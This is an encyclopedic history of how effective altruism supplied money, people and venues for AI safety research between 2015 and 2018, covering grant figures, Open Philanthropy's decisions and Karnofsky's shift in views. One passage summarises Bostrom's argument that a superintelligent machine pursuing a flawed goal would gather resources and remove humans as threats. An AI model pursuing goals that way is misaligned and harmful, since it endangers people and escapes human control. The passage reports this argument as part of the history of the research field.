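# Effective altruism and AI risk research, 2015 to 2018: money, people, movement problems and judgements of its influence

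## What effective altruism and AI risk research were in 2015

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on them. It grew out of charity evaluation and work on global poverty, and a group in Oxford chose its name in 2011. AI safety, which many people in 2015 still called AI risk research, is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. A few people had been doing it since about 2000, mostly at two small institutes. The field and the movement had separate origins but shared some people from early on. Between 2015 and 2018, effective altruism became a main source of money, recruits and meeting places for AI safety research.

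### From Singer's pond to the Centre for Effective Altruism

Effective altruists often trace the movement's reasoning to Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer wrote about nine million refugees in East Bengal, to whom richer countries were sending far too little food and shelter. He argued that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it should wade in, even though their clothes will get muddy.

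If the principle is right, distance doesn't matter, and a refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim on us as the child in the pond. Our duty is also no weaker because millions of other people could help, just as it would be no weaker if other bystanders had noticed the child and were doing nothing. Singer granted that we may know better how to help a neighbour than a stranger abroad, but he thought relief workers on the spot had mostly solved that problem. He concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that it is wrong to spend the money on fashionable clothes instead.

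The essay has much less about which gifts do the most good, the problem with which the movement's first organisations began. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, analysts at the hedge fund Bridgewater, had struggled to work out where to give their own money, according to a 2018 profile in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. In 2007 they founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few of them. In Oxford the philosopher Toby Ord compared health programmes in poor countries and found that their cost-effectiveness varied by many orders of magnitude. According to Sandberg (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a donor who did not compare programmes could easily lose 99% of the possible benefit. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they think most effective.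 In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good (the name is a rough count of the hours in a working life).

The two Oxford groups needed a parent charity so they could employ staff, and in early December 2011 seventeen people chose the name "Centre for Effective Altruism". The movement took its name from the charity. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, gives the definition he later drew up with advice from others in the movement: working out, with evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with given resources, and then using the answer to improve the world. "Good" means wellbeing, at least as a first approximation, with everyone's counting equally.

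Unlike Singer's principle, this definition does not oblige anyone to give. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% wanted the definition to leave out any demand for sacrifice. MacAskill also rejected the idea that effective altruists trust only randomised trials, and gave the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries as an example of a question that no trial can settle. He wrote the chapter after AI had become one of the movement's main concerns, so it is better evidence of how the movement's leaders wanted people to understand effective altruism in 2019 than of what its donors had in mind ten years earlier.

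### How the movement compares causes

In effective altruism, a cause is a problem that donors or workers choose to address, such as global poverty, farm animal suffering or risks from AI. GiveWell (2013) defined it more exactly as a set of problems or opportunities where the people involved are likely to deal with one another and judging their work takes overlapping knowledge. GiveWell's staff had found that they could hardly assess a single project without first learning who else funded the field and what those funders did not support.

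Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former reporter, had a fortune of about $14 billion by the end of 2017 and meant to give nearly all of it away, largely through their foundation, Good Ventures. With GiveWell they set up a research project, GiveWell Labs, to look beyond charities with proven results. In early 2012 its main work was choosing causes (Karnofsky 2012, *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*). GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving. By 2018 it was the largest funder of the effective altruism movement.

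Tuna, Karnofsky and their colleague Alexander Berger ranked long lists of causes by three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention other people, especially other large donors, pay to it. Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to make progress. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns these into quantities that multiply, under slightly different names:

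- scale: the good done for each per cent of the problem solved
- solvability: the per cent of the problem solved for each per cent added to the resources
- neglectedness: the per cent added to the resources by each extra dollar

Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar.

For example, 80,000 Hours puts yearly spending at about $300 billion on global health and under $100 million on factory farming. An extra $1 million would therefore raise spending on factory farming by at least 1% and spending on global health by about 0.0003%, roughly a 3,000-fold difference. If, purely for illustration, doubling the effort would solve a tenth of either problem, and solving global health were worth 100 times as much as ending factory farming, the $1 million would do 30 times as much good if spent on farm animals. A donor who thinks solving global health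 is worth 10,000 times as much would instead find that the money does about three times as much good in global health.

So the result can depend on a value judgement that spending figures cannot settle. 80,000 Hours concedes other weaknesses. Solvability is usually the hardest factor to score, because it is a forecast. Defining a problem more narrowly can make it look more pressing ("malaria" will score higher than "global health"). And low spending is a good sign only if other people have ignored the problem for bad reasons, since they may have looked at it and sensibly given up.

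For AI, scale is mostly what matters. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, and if future people count, very little else is as large. In 80,000 Hours' scoring table, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million ranks equal to saving 100,000 years of healthy life every year. The scores also use expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. In 2016, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, this method put risks from AI more than a thousand times above health in the developing world, which came last of the ten areas listed. 80,000 Hours calls the trade-offs behind its table extremely uncertain, but readers who accepted them even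 roughly had a strong reason to shift their focus from poverty to AI.

### AI risk research before 2015

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, is the older of the two institutes that did most of the early work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated mission at first was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, but *Timeline of AI safety* records that the emphasis later moved to reducing the danger of an unfriendly one. The investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were key early funders of this kind of work, which had close ties to transhumanism, the hope of radically improving human bodies and lifespans through technology. MIRI's own research used more mathematics and formal logic than most machine learning research.

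Yudkowsky also drew a following online. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson and others started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, with support from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky's posts there on how to reason well led to LessWrong, a forum whose regulars call themselves rationalists. MIRI ran the forum, and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, wrote in *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (2013) that much of the movement's own analysis and discussion took place there.

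The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford University in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with money from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. AI was not its main subject at first. Sandberg, who joined in 2006, recalls that the institute worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement in its early years, partly because grants for that work covered its costs. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew until it became the book. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers over the next two years. The university closed the institute in April 2024.

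Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. He argues that once machines reach human ability, a fast or moderately fast rise far beyond it is more likely than a slow one, and that the first system to get there might be too powerful for anyone to oppose. He also argues that intelligence does not bring good aims with it, so a superintelligent machine could have any final goal, such as making paperclips or calculating the digits of pi. Almost any such goal would give the machine reason to gather resources and remove threats, and people are both a possible threat and a source of usable atoms. On this account, human extinction is a side effect of the machine pursuing a flawed goal, and the machine need not hate anyone or misunderstand its instructions.

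GiveWell and Open Philanthropy reviewed the whole subject in August 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) calls the argument highly speculative but the risk worth preparing for. The loss of control Bostrom described would seem to require a machine of very broad scope that chooses its own actions to reach a goal, and narrower tools might change the world first. Early work might also prove redundant if better-informed people took over once the danger came closer, but the reviewers thought a new research field could take many years to build. They also noted that MIRI and FHI had done little work on governments using AI as a weapon or for social control. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought this might be among the most serious and least studied dangers.

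Hardly anyone was working on AI risk. MIRI and FHI each had about $1 million a year. In mid-2014 Yudkowsky complained that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on existential risk from AI, and the investor and blogger Peter (2016), in *The AI Safety Landscape*, found the complaint somewhat plausible. Peter credited *Superintelligence* with much of the change that followed, because it looked academic and neutral enough for people to cite, unlike MIRI's writings. This is one observer's impression, but it is consistent with Elon Musk's and Bill Gates's public praise for the book.

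The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer group in Boston led by the physicist Max Tegmark, began in 2014. It held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Its open letter called for work to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and leading researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. GiveWell's reviewers could not tell how many signers of the letter meant to endorse the worry about losing control of machines.

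### Shared people, separate groups

Some of the movement's founders cared about these risks well before 2015. Ough points out in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Ord was both a researcher at FHI and a founder of Giving What We Can. Nick Beckstead, one of the seventeen who chose the movement's name in 2011, wrote his doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future. In 2014 Ord, Beckstead and MacAskill wrote a report on unprecedented technological risks with Bostrom and others at FHI. GiveWell's staff talked with Tallinn and people from MIRI as early as 2011, and by 2015 Muehlhauser had left MIRI to become a research analyst at GiveWell. An early *EA Handbook* includes a chapter by Beckstead, Singer and Matt Wage on preventing human extinction, and a piece by Yudkowsky.

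*Some early history of effective altruism* (Anthis, 2022) describes the movement as four overlapping communities that came together between 2008 and 2012: MIRI and LessWrong, GiveWell and Good Ventures, the Oxford groups, and Felicifia, a discussion forum for utilitarians. On this view, AI researchers were part of the movement from the start.

Muehlhauser's *Four focus areas of effective altruism* lists work on existential risk alongside poverty, animals and building the movement, but notes that Karnofsky and the researcher Paul Christiano doubted the case for working on existential risk directly. They argued that even if nearly all value lies in the far future, reducing poverty now might do more to secure it.

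The money was mostly separate too. By Sandberg's figures, about 60% of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 came from Martin's school at Oxford, 20% from the reinsurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. He says that effective altruists took up existential risk from FHI, and that FHI learned from them to choose topics where its work would make a difference that nobody else's would. He is an insider recalling friends, but the dates support his account that existential risk research came first, since FHI was six years old and MIRI eleven when the movement got its name.

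Several other organisations had a part in what followed. The starting years here are those in *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Organisation | Start | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2013 | Research centre at Cambridge University, a sibling of FHI |
| AI Impacts | 2014 | Project that gathers evidence and expert opinion on the future of AI |
| OpenAI | 2015 | AI developer, at first a nonprofit, with backing from Musk and Sam Altman |
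| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | Research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 2017 | Charity that supports research groups and for a time made grants with Tallinn's money |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017 | One of the Effective Altruism Funds, which pool and regrant donations |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 2019 | Policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington |
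| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2019 | Successor to the Berkeley initiative in granting Tallinn's money |
| Anthropic | 2021 | AI company that Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff founded |
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | Grant-making fund that collapsed within the year, along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX |

From 2015, much more money and many more people moved between effective altruism and AI safety, and people have argued about the results ever since. They disagree about how much of the field's growth the movement caused, since Musk, Tallinn and the signers of the open letter had come to the subject by other routes. They also disagree about what was wrong with how the movement ran its organisations, how candid it was and how well it checked its own claims, and about whether those faults harmed the research.

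## Grant records: who paid for AI safety work

Spending on AI safety nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016, according to an estimate that Seb Farquhar posted on the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) blog and AI Impacts republished as *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). In 2014 MIRI and FHI did almost all the work and spent $1.75 million between them. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme, and together they spent perhaps $6.6 million.

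Farquhar counted organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. Some described themselves that way, and people in the field pointed out others. If only some of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated that share. He tried to count money when researchers spent it rather than when donors announced it, since university grants can take months to arrive. He had no budgets for companies, so he asked researchers roughly how many people worked on safety and allowed $300,000 for each, including overheads and computing.

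CEA's version has the full breakdown. The table gives it in millions of dollars, with the smallest categories combined.

| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
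| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

Strategy means research on how AI development might unfold and what governments and developers should do about it. Its share of spending fell from 46% in 2014 to 23% in 2016. Farquhar thought the share fell probably because it was less clear how to train people for strategy work than for technical research. His figures aren't always consistent. He wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but in his table they grew by about 60%. He called the 2017 forecast a very loose guess. One of his charts shows it as $10.5 million, partly because the chart includes $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that teaches reasoning skills.

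The totals cover only people who saw themselves as working on AI safety. They leave out computer scientists who did related work, such as verifying that software behaves correctly, for other reasons, and anyone working on near-term AI policy. Effective altruists were therefore bound to make up a larger share of the people counted than of computer science as a whole. Company salaries also exaggerate the growth. Farquhar estimated that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI cost about ten times as much there, and several key researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to OpenAI or DeepMind.

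### Musk's $10 million

Much of the growth in 2016 came from the $10 million that Musk gave the Future of Life Institute for research grants after its Puerto Rico conference. According to the institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people attended the three-day conference, and Tallinn paid for all of it. It can't have cost him much more than $145,000, about what the institute spent on all its conferences that year. Musk attended the conference. CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that he advised, announced his gift on 15 January 2015. In the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Musk says he agreed with the leading AI researchers who had called safety important.

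Tegmark reported in *AI grant results* (2015) that about 300 applicants asked for about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to send full proposals, and on 1 July the institute announced 37 winners. Musk had capped his contribution to this round at $6 million, to be paid in equal parts over three years. Open Philanthropy had followed the reviewing closely and thought the institute would have to turn down good proposals, so it added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total. The extra money also made it easier to fund one- and two-year projects, which did not fit well with Musk's three-year payment schedule.

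The individual awards add up to $6.7 million, but the annual report gives a total of $7.1 million and the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The largest, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a new research centre on AI strategy. The other 36 ranged from about $20,000 to $343,000 and went mostly to university researchers. For example, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 to study how an AI system can act cautiously in situations its designers did not foresee.

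Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the projects a year and a half after they began. The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers resulting from the grants and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition and now led Open Philanthropy's AI grants, thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they seemed unlikely to have happened otherwise. Open Philanthropy probably wouldn't have funded the six projects on policy and strategy. Eight grants went to people or groups within effective altruism, who were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway.

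Dewey had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements. But if he was right, the money made the most difference when it went to people outside the movement. One drawback of funding them, which Open Philanthropy had become more worried about, was that researchers might describe their existing work as safety research without changing it.

It is even less clear what would have happened without Open Philanthropy's own contribution (the "counterfactual", in effective altruists' terms). When it decided to give, about eight of the 37 projects were below the funding cutoff. The institute might have funded some of them anyway by trimming other grants. Six of the eight had gone fairly well by 2017. Amodei, who sat on the review panel, had argued in the first round for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy thought would otherwise have been rejected. Ten passed that round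 and four won grants. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, thought this influence was worth the money but was less sure it was worth his time.

### The movement's share of spending in 2016

How much of the $6.56 million came from donors tied to effective altruism? Farquhar's itemised budgets allow a rough calculation:

- MIRI spent $1.75 million besides its Future of Life Institute grants.
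- Work on the Future of Life Institute's grants cost about $2.29 million. Open Philanthropy's sixth of that is $0.38 million, and Musk's part is $1.91 million.
- Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley spent $0.05 million, which can count as Open Philanthropy's money.
- Company teams cost $1.60 million.
- The remaining $0.87 million was mostly FHI's core budget, and FHI got most of its money from academic grants.

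Suppose that MIRI's donors all count as tied to the movement and Musk does not. Then the movement's donors paid 1.75 + 0.38 + 0.05 = $2.18 million, which is 33% of the total. Without the company salaries the total is $4.96 million, and their share rises to 44%. Other choices give very different answers:

| Donors counted as tied to the movement | Amount | Share of all spending | Share without company salaries |
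|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy only | $0.60 million | 9% | 12% |
| Open Philanthropy and all MIRI's donors | $2.18 million | 33% | 44% |
| The same, plus Musk | $4.09 million | 62% | 82% |

The first row includes $0.17 million for MIRI because about four months of a one-year, $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy fell in 2016. The middle row is probably the fairest, though a little generous. Open Philanthropy considered MIRI part of the effective altruism community, but Thiel and Tallinn had been funding MIRI since before the movement had a name. Musk became interested in the subject through Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference, and his money paid for more of the year's work than Open Philanthropy's did.

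### Open Philanthropy's grants to 2018

Open Philanthropy soon became a much larger donor. The table lists its main AI grants up to 2018, except for the $30 million grant to OpenAI described in its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). Recipients may spend "general support" on anything, not just one named project.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose and term |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | More awards in the 2015 competition |
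| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Launch of the centre, five years |
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | General support, one year |
| March 2017 | FHI | £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) | General support |
| July 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2,400,000 | Technical safety research, four years |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | General support, three years |
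| May 2018 | AI fellowship | about $1,245,000 | Seven PhD students, five years |
| May 2018 | Ought, a nonprofit | $525,000 | General support |
| July 2018 | FHI | up to £13,428,434 ($12,250,810 committed) | AI, biosecurity and broad strategy, three years |

These nine grants total about $29.4 million, slightly less than the one to OpenAI. If Berkeley, Montreal, MIRI and FHI spent theirs evenly, together they had about $7 million a year from mid-2018, more than Farquhar's total for the whole field in 2016. But some of FHI's share was for biosecurity, and Open Philanthropy revised the amount several times until January 2021.

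Of these grants, the one to Berkeley is perhaps the most likely to have made a difference. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of that money was already committed or soon would be, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding. It knew of no other donor likely to provide that soon. However, Russell had applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, and Open Philanthropy chose the size of its grant without waiting for the result. It estimated a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation in the view of at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

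Open Philanthropy looked much harder at the quality of MIRI's research. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. MIRI sent five recent results, and four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the four that had been written up. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme, which dealt with the mathematical foundations of reliable machine reasoning, such as how to assign sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too long to check.

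The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that the results amounted to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. (Transformative AI is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that brings a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution.)

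Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 anyway, about a quarter of MIRI's yearly budget. MIRI (2016) called it the largest grant it had ever received. Few people were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. Open Philanthropy wanted to reward MIRI for its early writing on how to align AI with human values, and to compensate it for the time its senior staff spent on the review.

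In October 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support to $1.25 million a year, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main new evidence was a leading machine learning researcher's very positive review of "logical induction", a result MIRI had not yet written up when Open Philanthropy reviewed its work for the first grant. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. One favourable review is thin evidence for so large an increase, and Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after considering its advisers' opinions as a whole. It gave the money because it saw a small but real chance that the research would prove extremely valuable. A large grant therefore doesn't show that the work was good, or even that the donor thought it was.

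FHI's finances changed most. When Open Philanthropy (2017) gave it £1.6 million, the institute's income was about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants. FHI planned to put £1 million into reserves so that it could promise people jobs before knowing whether its next academic grant would come through. Open Philanthropy worried that more money might add little, because much of FHI's best work was Bostrom's and he already had funding. The next year it nonetheless offered up to about £4.5 million a year, more than four times FHI's earlier income, and FHI came to rely heavily on this one donor.

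Most of the students who received the fellowship were known for machine learning work outside AI safety. Noam Brown, for example, had helped create the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker. According to *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018), Open Philanthropy chose the seven fellows from more than 180 applicants, partly for their interest in making AI's long-term effects a central focus of their research. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the cost as $1,135,000. The cost was an estimate because tuition fees and exchange rates could change.

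### Money for the movement itself

Open Philanthropy also funded effective altruism organisations. In March 2017 it gave the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) $2.5 million in general support, when CEA had spent less than $5 million in its whole history. *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), published by CEA, disclosed that Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, was also a trustee of CEA. He therefore had a duty to look after CEA's interests while judging whether it deserved the money. Beckstead was also the main investigator for the first MIRI grant and both FHI grants.

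Not all of this was spending on AI safety. Open Philanthropy (2017) stressed CEA's success in getting people to pledge money to charity, and expected at least $150 million to reach effective charities that would not have received it otherwise. It also valued CEA for bringing talented people into the movement, some of whom could go on to work on AI. In June 2018 Open Philanthropy gave CEA another £2 million ($2,688,000). It described the first grant as helping the effective altruism community grow, and the second as helping the community of people focused on global catastrophic risks.

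A third grant to CEA was more closely linked to AI research. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — New Discretionary Fund* (2018) describes $5 million for Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy and a research associate at FHI, to give away as he saw fit. Open Philanthropy's theory was that Shulman could use this first $5 million better than it could use its own last $5 million. One of his ideas was to pay for studies of when transformative AI might arrive.

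Tallinn was the other major individual donor with close ties to these groups. After the Puerto Rico conference, he gave through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and from 2019 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given about $30 million to AI safety by 2023. MIRI's other large donors included Blake Borgeson, who gave it $300,000 in 2016.

### Dependence on a few donors

Farquhar had warned that funding might drop sharply in 2018, when the grants supporting FHI and the Future of Life Institute's grantees were due to end. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant more than made up for this at FHI, but left the field more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. Open Philanthropy tried to limit this dependence at some organisations. For example, it planned to provide just under half of CEA's budget, though CEA would still be in trouble if Open Philanthropy lost interest.

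In 2022 Open Philanthropy spent about $73 million on AI safety, roughly 11 times Farquhar's estimate of the whole field's spending in 2016. Some smaller funders relied on it, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy that year. The Future of Life Institute was run mostly by volunteers in 2015 and had more than 35 full-time staff by 2026.

Companies have also become a major source of money. The safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, cost between $19 million and $54 million in 2023, according to a rough estimate. Farquhar's figure for company teams in 2016 was $1.6 million. Governments were slower to fund this research. The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for it over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of which came from Open Philanthropy.

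## Open Philanthropy's change of mind and its grant to OpenAI

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, doubted the case for AI safety work for years before he made it a priority. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and he took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy explained its reasons at the time in unusual detail, but has published far less about the results.

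### Karnofsky's early doubts

Karnofsky first heard about the dangers of advanced AI in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people who later became part of effective altruism. He described his reaction in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (September 2016). He accepted that very powerful AI was possible in principle and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. But he did not feel qualified to judge MIRI's arguments, so he looked at who endorsed them and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. He assumed that computer scientists had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to make them.

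By 2012 Karnofsky thought he had found one. MIRI's supporters imagined advanced AI as an "agent", which chooses its own actions to reach a goal. He thought it could just as well be a "tool", which works out an answer and leaves the decision to its user. For example, route-planning software can recommend a road without driving the car. None of the MIRI supporters he asked had a good explanation of why agents were likely, and friends in technical jobs often found the idea of a tool natural.

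He also disliked how many of these supporters argued. They told him that MIRI's goal mattered so much that even a minute chance of success put it ahead of every other charity. Such an argument can justify almost any project if someone claims large enough stakes. MIRI's own staff called it "Pascal's mugging" and rejected it.

Karnofsky also had doubts about the wider community around MIRI. He enjoyed its blogs and its intense style of debate, but its members seemed to have accomplished little, and he found some of them hard to work with. Their projects also lacked what he called feedback loops, meaning chances to try something, see how it goes and correct it. Members pointed him to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, an essay of about five pages which concludes that utilitarians should simply minimise existential risk. Friends on whom he tried such arguments tended to find them "crazy in a way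 that's hard to refute explicitly". He suspected that he liked the community's ideas partly because its members talked the way he did, and he resolved to become more like people with solid achievements.

### What changed his mind

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people working on machine learning. Many of their colleagues were uninterested in MIRI's topics or avoided them for fear of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the risk. By June 2014, five months into a short investigation, he guessed that researchers were neglecting a real problem.

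The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind most. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his own distinction between tools and agents. Friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. After the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, he gave up the idea that experts had strong counterarguments they weren't sharing.

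Progress in machine learning had also weakened Karnofsky's argument about tools. He came to think that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does, might make agents easier to build than tools. He had also assumed that people would generally be able to see how a program reached its answer, but this looked extremely hard with deep learning.

Karnofsky concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. This reasonably answers his old objection, but it is a weaker argument that the danger is real. If most AI researchers had never thought much about the question, their failure to produce a good rebuttal is little evidence that none exists. The case for the danger had to come from elsewhere, and Karnofsky got much of it from people he knew through effective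 altruism.

Karnofsky's opinion of the movement was rising too. He thought it had spotted an important problem early, and Open Philanthropy's own search kept leading to causes that effective altruists already favoured, such as farm animal welfare and preventing pandemics. Carl Shulman's careful reasoning impressed him. He also found that key staff at MIRI and FHI usually thought they could show that their main scenarios had at least a 1% or 10% chance, rather than relying on infinitesimal probabilities. He came to see the movement as Open Philanthropy's natural peer group and decided to fund its growth, with Nick Beckstead in charge.

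Karnofsky acknowledged that AI was a large part of why he trusted the movement more, and that trusting it more made him readier to believe its arguments about AI. He also thought that his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part (Beckstead was his housemate). He still believed that many effective altruists cared too little about feedback loops, and he accepted that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones. His account is a recollection explaining decisions he had already made, but his published critique from 2012 is good evidence that he had been a sceptic.

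### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky had also been reading history, and was surprised by how often people had achieved something important through long-range planning or simple logical argument, without much trial and error. His examples included Bell Labs and DARPA. By 2016 he had a general theory of giving that allowed for such projects.

A donor who practises hits-based giving funds many projects that are likely to fail, hoping that a few succeed enough to justify all of them. Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, wrote that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work with more than a 90% chance of failure. He was applying expected value, by which a grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 early deaths counts the same as one that will certainly prevent 500.

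Karnofsky thought philanthropy's past successes had often been long shots. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research that led to the Green Revolution, and the heiress Katharine McCormick is said to have been the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky admitted that such examples leave out the bold projects that failed, but argued that his came from a fairly small pool of prominent philanthropists, so there could not be a vast number of forgotten failures.

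Hits-based giving meant that Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence, defer to experts, expect to justify every grant fully in writing or put "extremely high weight" on avoiding conflicts of interest. Karnofsky lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, and he argued that refusing their advice could make Open Philanthropy miss some of its best grants. Staff would limit the risk from conflicts of interest by telling decision-makers about relevant relationships, looking for the best counterarguments and consulting colleagues who had no such ties.

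Karnofsky expected outsiders to see many good grants as overconfident and poorly informed, and admitted there was a real risk that they would be right. A donor who expects most grants to fail can explain away almost any single failure, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether Open Philanthropy chose well unless it says beforehand what would count as success. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still publishes principles for hits-based giving.

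### A 10% chance within 20 years

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in May, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, and was highly confident that even the most thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. AI would count as transformative if, for instance, it could do the jobs that most full-time workers held in 2016, without human help and at a similar cost.

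Surveys of experts gave some support. In a 2014 survey by the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom, the median researcher saw a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2024. But Karnofsky thought that people had answered such surveys without much thought, and that those interested in the question might be unusually enthusiastic.

He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. All three were fairly early in their careers, but he considered them at the cutting edge of the field. They and three other young researchers listed important kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. The list wasn't clearly long, and no item clearly required many major breakthroughs or decades of trial and error. The group's combined estimates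 pointed to at least a 10% chance within 20 years.

For comparison, Karnofsky gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat in the same period. He conceded that his advisers were not a representative sample and that he could not share much of what had persuaded him, so readers could not check the most important input to his argument.

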